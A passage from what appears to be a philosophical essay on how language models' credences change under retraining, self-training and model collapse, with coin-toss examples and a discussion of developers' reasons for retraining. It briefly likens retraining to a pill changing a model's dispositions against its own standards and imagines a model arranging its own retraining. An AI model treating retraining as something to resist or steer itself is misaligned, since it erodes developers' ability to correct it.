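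Chains of real models can also lose the rarer features of their original data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who popularised the term "model collapse", found that these features gradually disappeared when they trained successive language models on the output of earlier ones. A chain without priors shows how this can happen. Each model estimates how often a coin lands heads from 100 tosses, then generates 100 tosses for the next model. If the first estimate is 10 per cent, the average over many chains stays at 10 per cent, so the estimates have the martingale property. But the estimate in each chain varies at random until it reaches 0 or 100 per cent, where it stays, and nine chains in ten end at 0 and produce no more heads.

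The variation in the tosses is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the estimated frequency of heads. On average it falls by 1 per cent with each model, and by half after about 69 models. The loss is much smaller if each model is trained on the original 100 tosses and everything generated since. Each later batch then has less effect on the estimate, and on average at least 99 per cent of the original variation is never lost. A model's estimate can still be overconfident, because after nine further batches the record contains 1,000 tosses, but only the original 100 carry any information about the coin.

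Training on a model's own output can still be useful. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models on artificial text and found that the models' degrees of belief were inconsistent overall. Further training on text the models had generated gradually made those beliefs coherent. Kim and colleagues similarly fine-tuned a model using its own later answers as targets, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

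A coherent set of beliefs can still be false, and Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct. Thinking over existing beliefs can remove contradictions among them, but it adds no new information about the world.

### Who changes the prior

In most of these cases the developer, rather than the model, chooses the new prior, often for a reason such as a failed evaluation. For the model, retraining resembles taking the mind-altering pill, because its dispositions change for reasons it might not accept by its own standards. But a developer who implants a false claim in a model for an experiment does not come to believe it. So, unlike in the coin example, no single agent both chooses the new prior and adopts it.

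Levi's demand for a good reason therefore applies to the developer, and it helps to ask whether that reason concerns accuracy. A developer might retrain a model after finding that it is overconfident about medical questions, which is a reason to think different weights would give better credences, or after finding that users like confident answers, which is a reason to expect different weights to sell better. Both findings may lead to the same kind of training, and we can't tell from the model's credences afterwards which reason the developer had.

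Self-training is a less clear case because the model supplies its own targets, but in the experiments above, researchers still decided that the model should match them. If a model examined its own standards, found fault with them and arranged the training that changed them, it would be closer to re-selecting its prior. Its old standards would then have helped produce the new ones.

Retraining can be described as learning under a larger prior, but this does not make it look any more like a response to evidence. Diaconis and Zabell's theorem makes the description easy to obtain. Language models give every possible token some probability, however small, so for texts up to any fixed length retraining meets the theorem's condition, and one can always invent a proposition that the old model supposedly learned. Suppose retraining lowers a model's probability for heads from 0.7 to 0.5, and both versions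 treat tosses as independent. A report of 100 tails in a row becomes about 10²² times more probable, so the old model would have had to give the invented proposition a probability below one in 10²².

Successive versions of a model can disagree without either being irrational, like the husband and wife with different priors. Suppose that after three heads, an old version gives "fair" a credence of 0.61 and its replacement gives 0.15. A bookmaker could profit from a company that let both versions trade bets, but the company could prevent this without making them agree, by letting only one of them trade.

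The demand is stronger when the developer can foresee the change. If a company knows that its next model will be much less confident about some question, and expects that model to be more accurate, it already has a reason to distrust the current model's answer. If it expects the change to be a side effect of making the model more agreeable, it has a reason to distrust the next model's answer. Forcing the two versions to give the same answer would not solve the problem in either case.

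A general requirement that versions agree would also set a standard that even a single version does not yet meet. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested often gave incoherent probabilities across separate conversations, although their weights had not changed. Users can more reasonably expect coherence within one conversation, and an explanation when a new version gives a very different answer on the same evidence. A doctor who relied on the old answer needs to know whether the new version draws on better studies or is only more cautious.

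To give that explanation, a developer needs a record of what each version learned from. Training a new model from scratch on the full record is roughly like replaying the evidence under a new prior, while continuing to train the existing weights is more like starting from current credences. If the record includes text by earlier versions, training from scratch can count the same evidence twice, because the model learns from the original sources and again from what earlier versions wrote about them.
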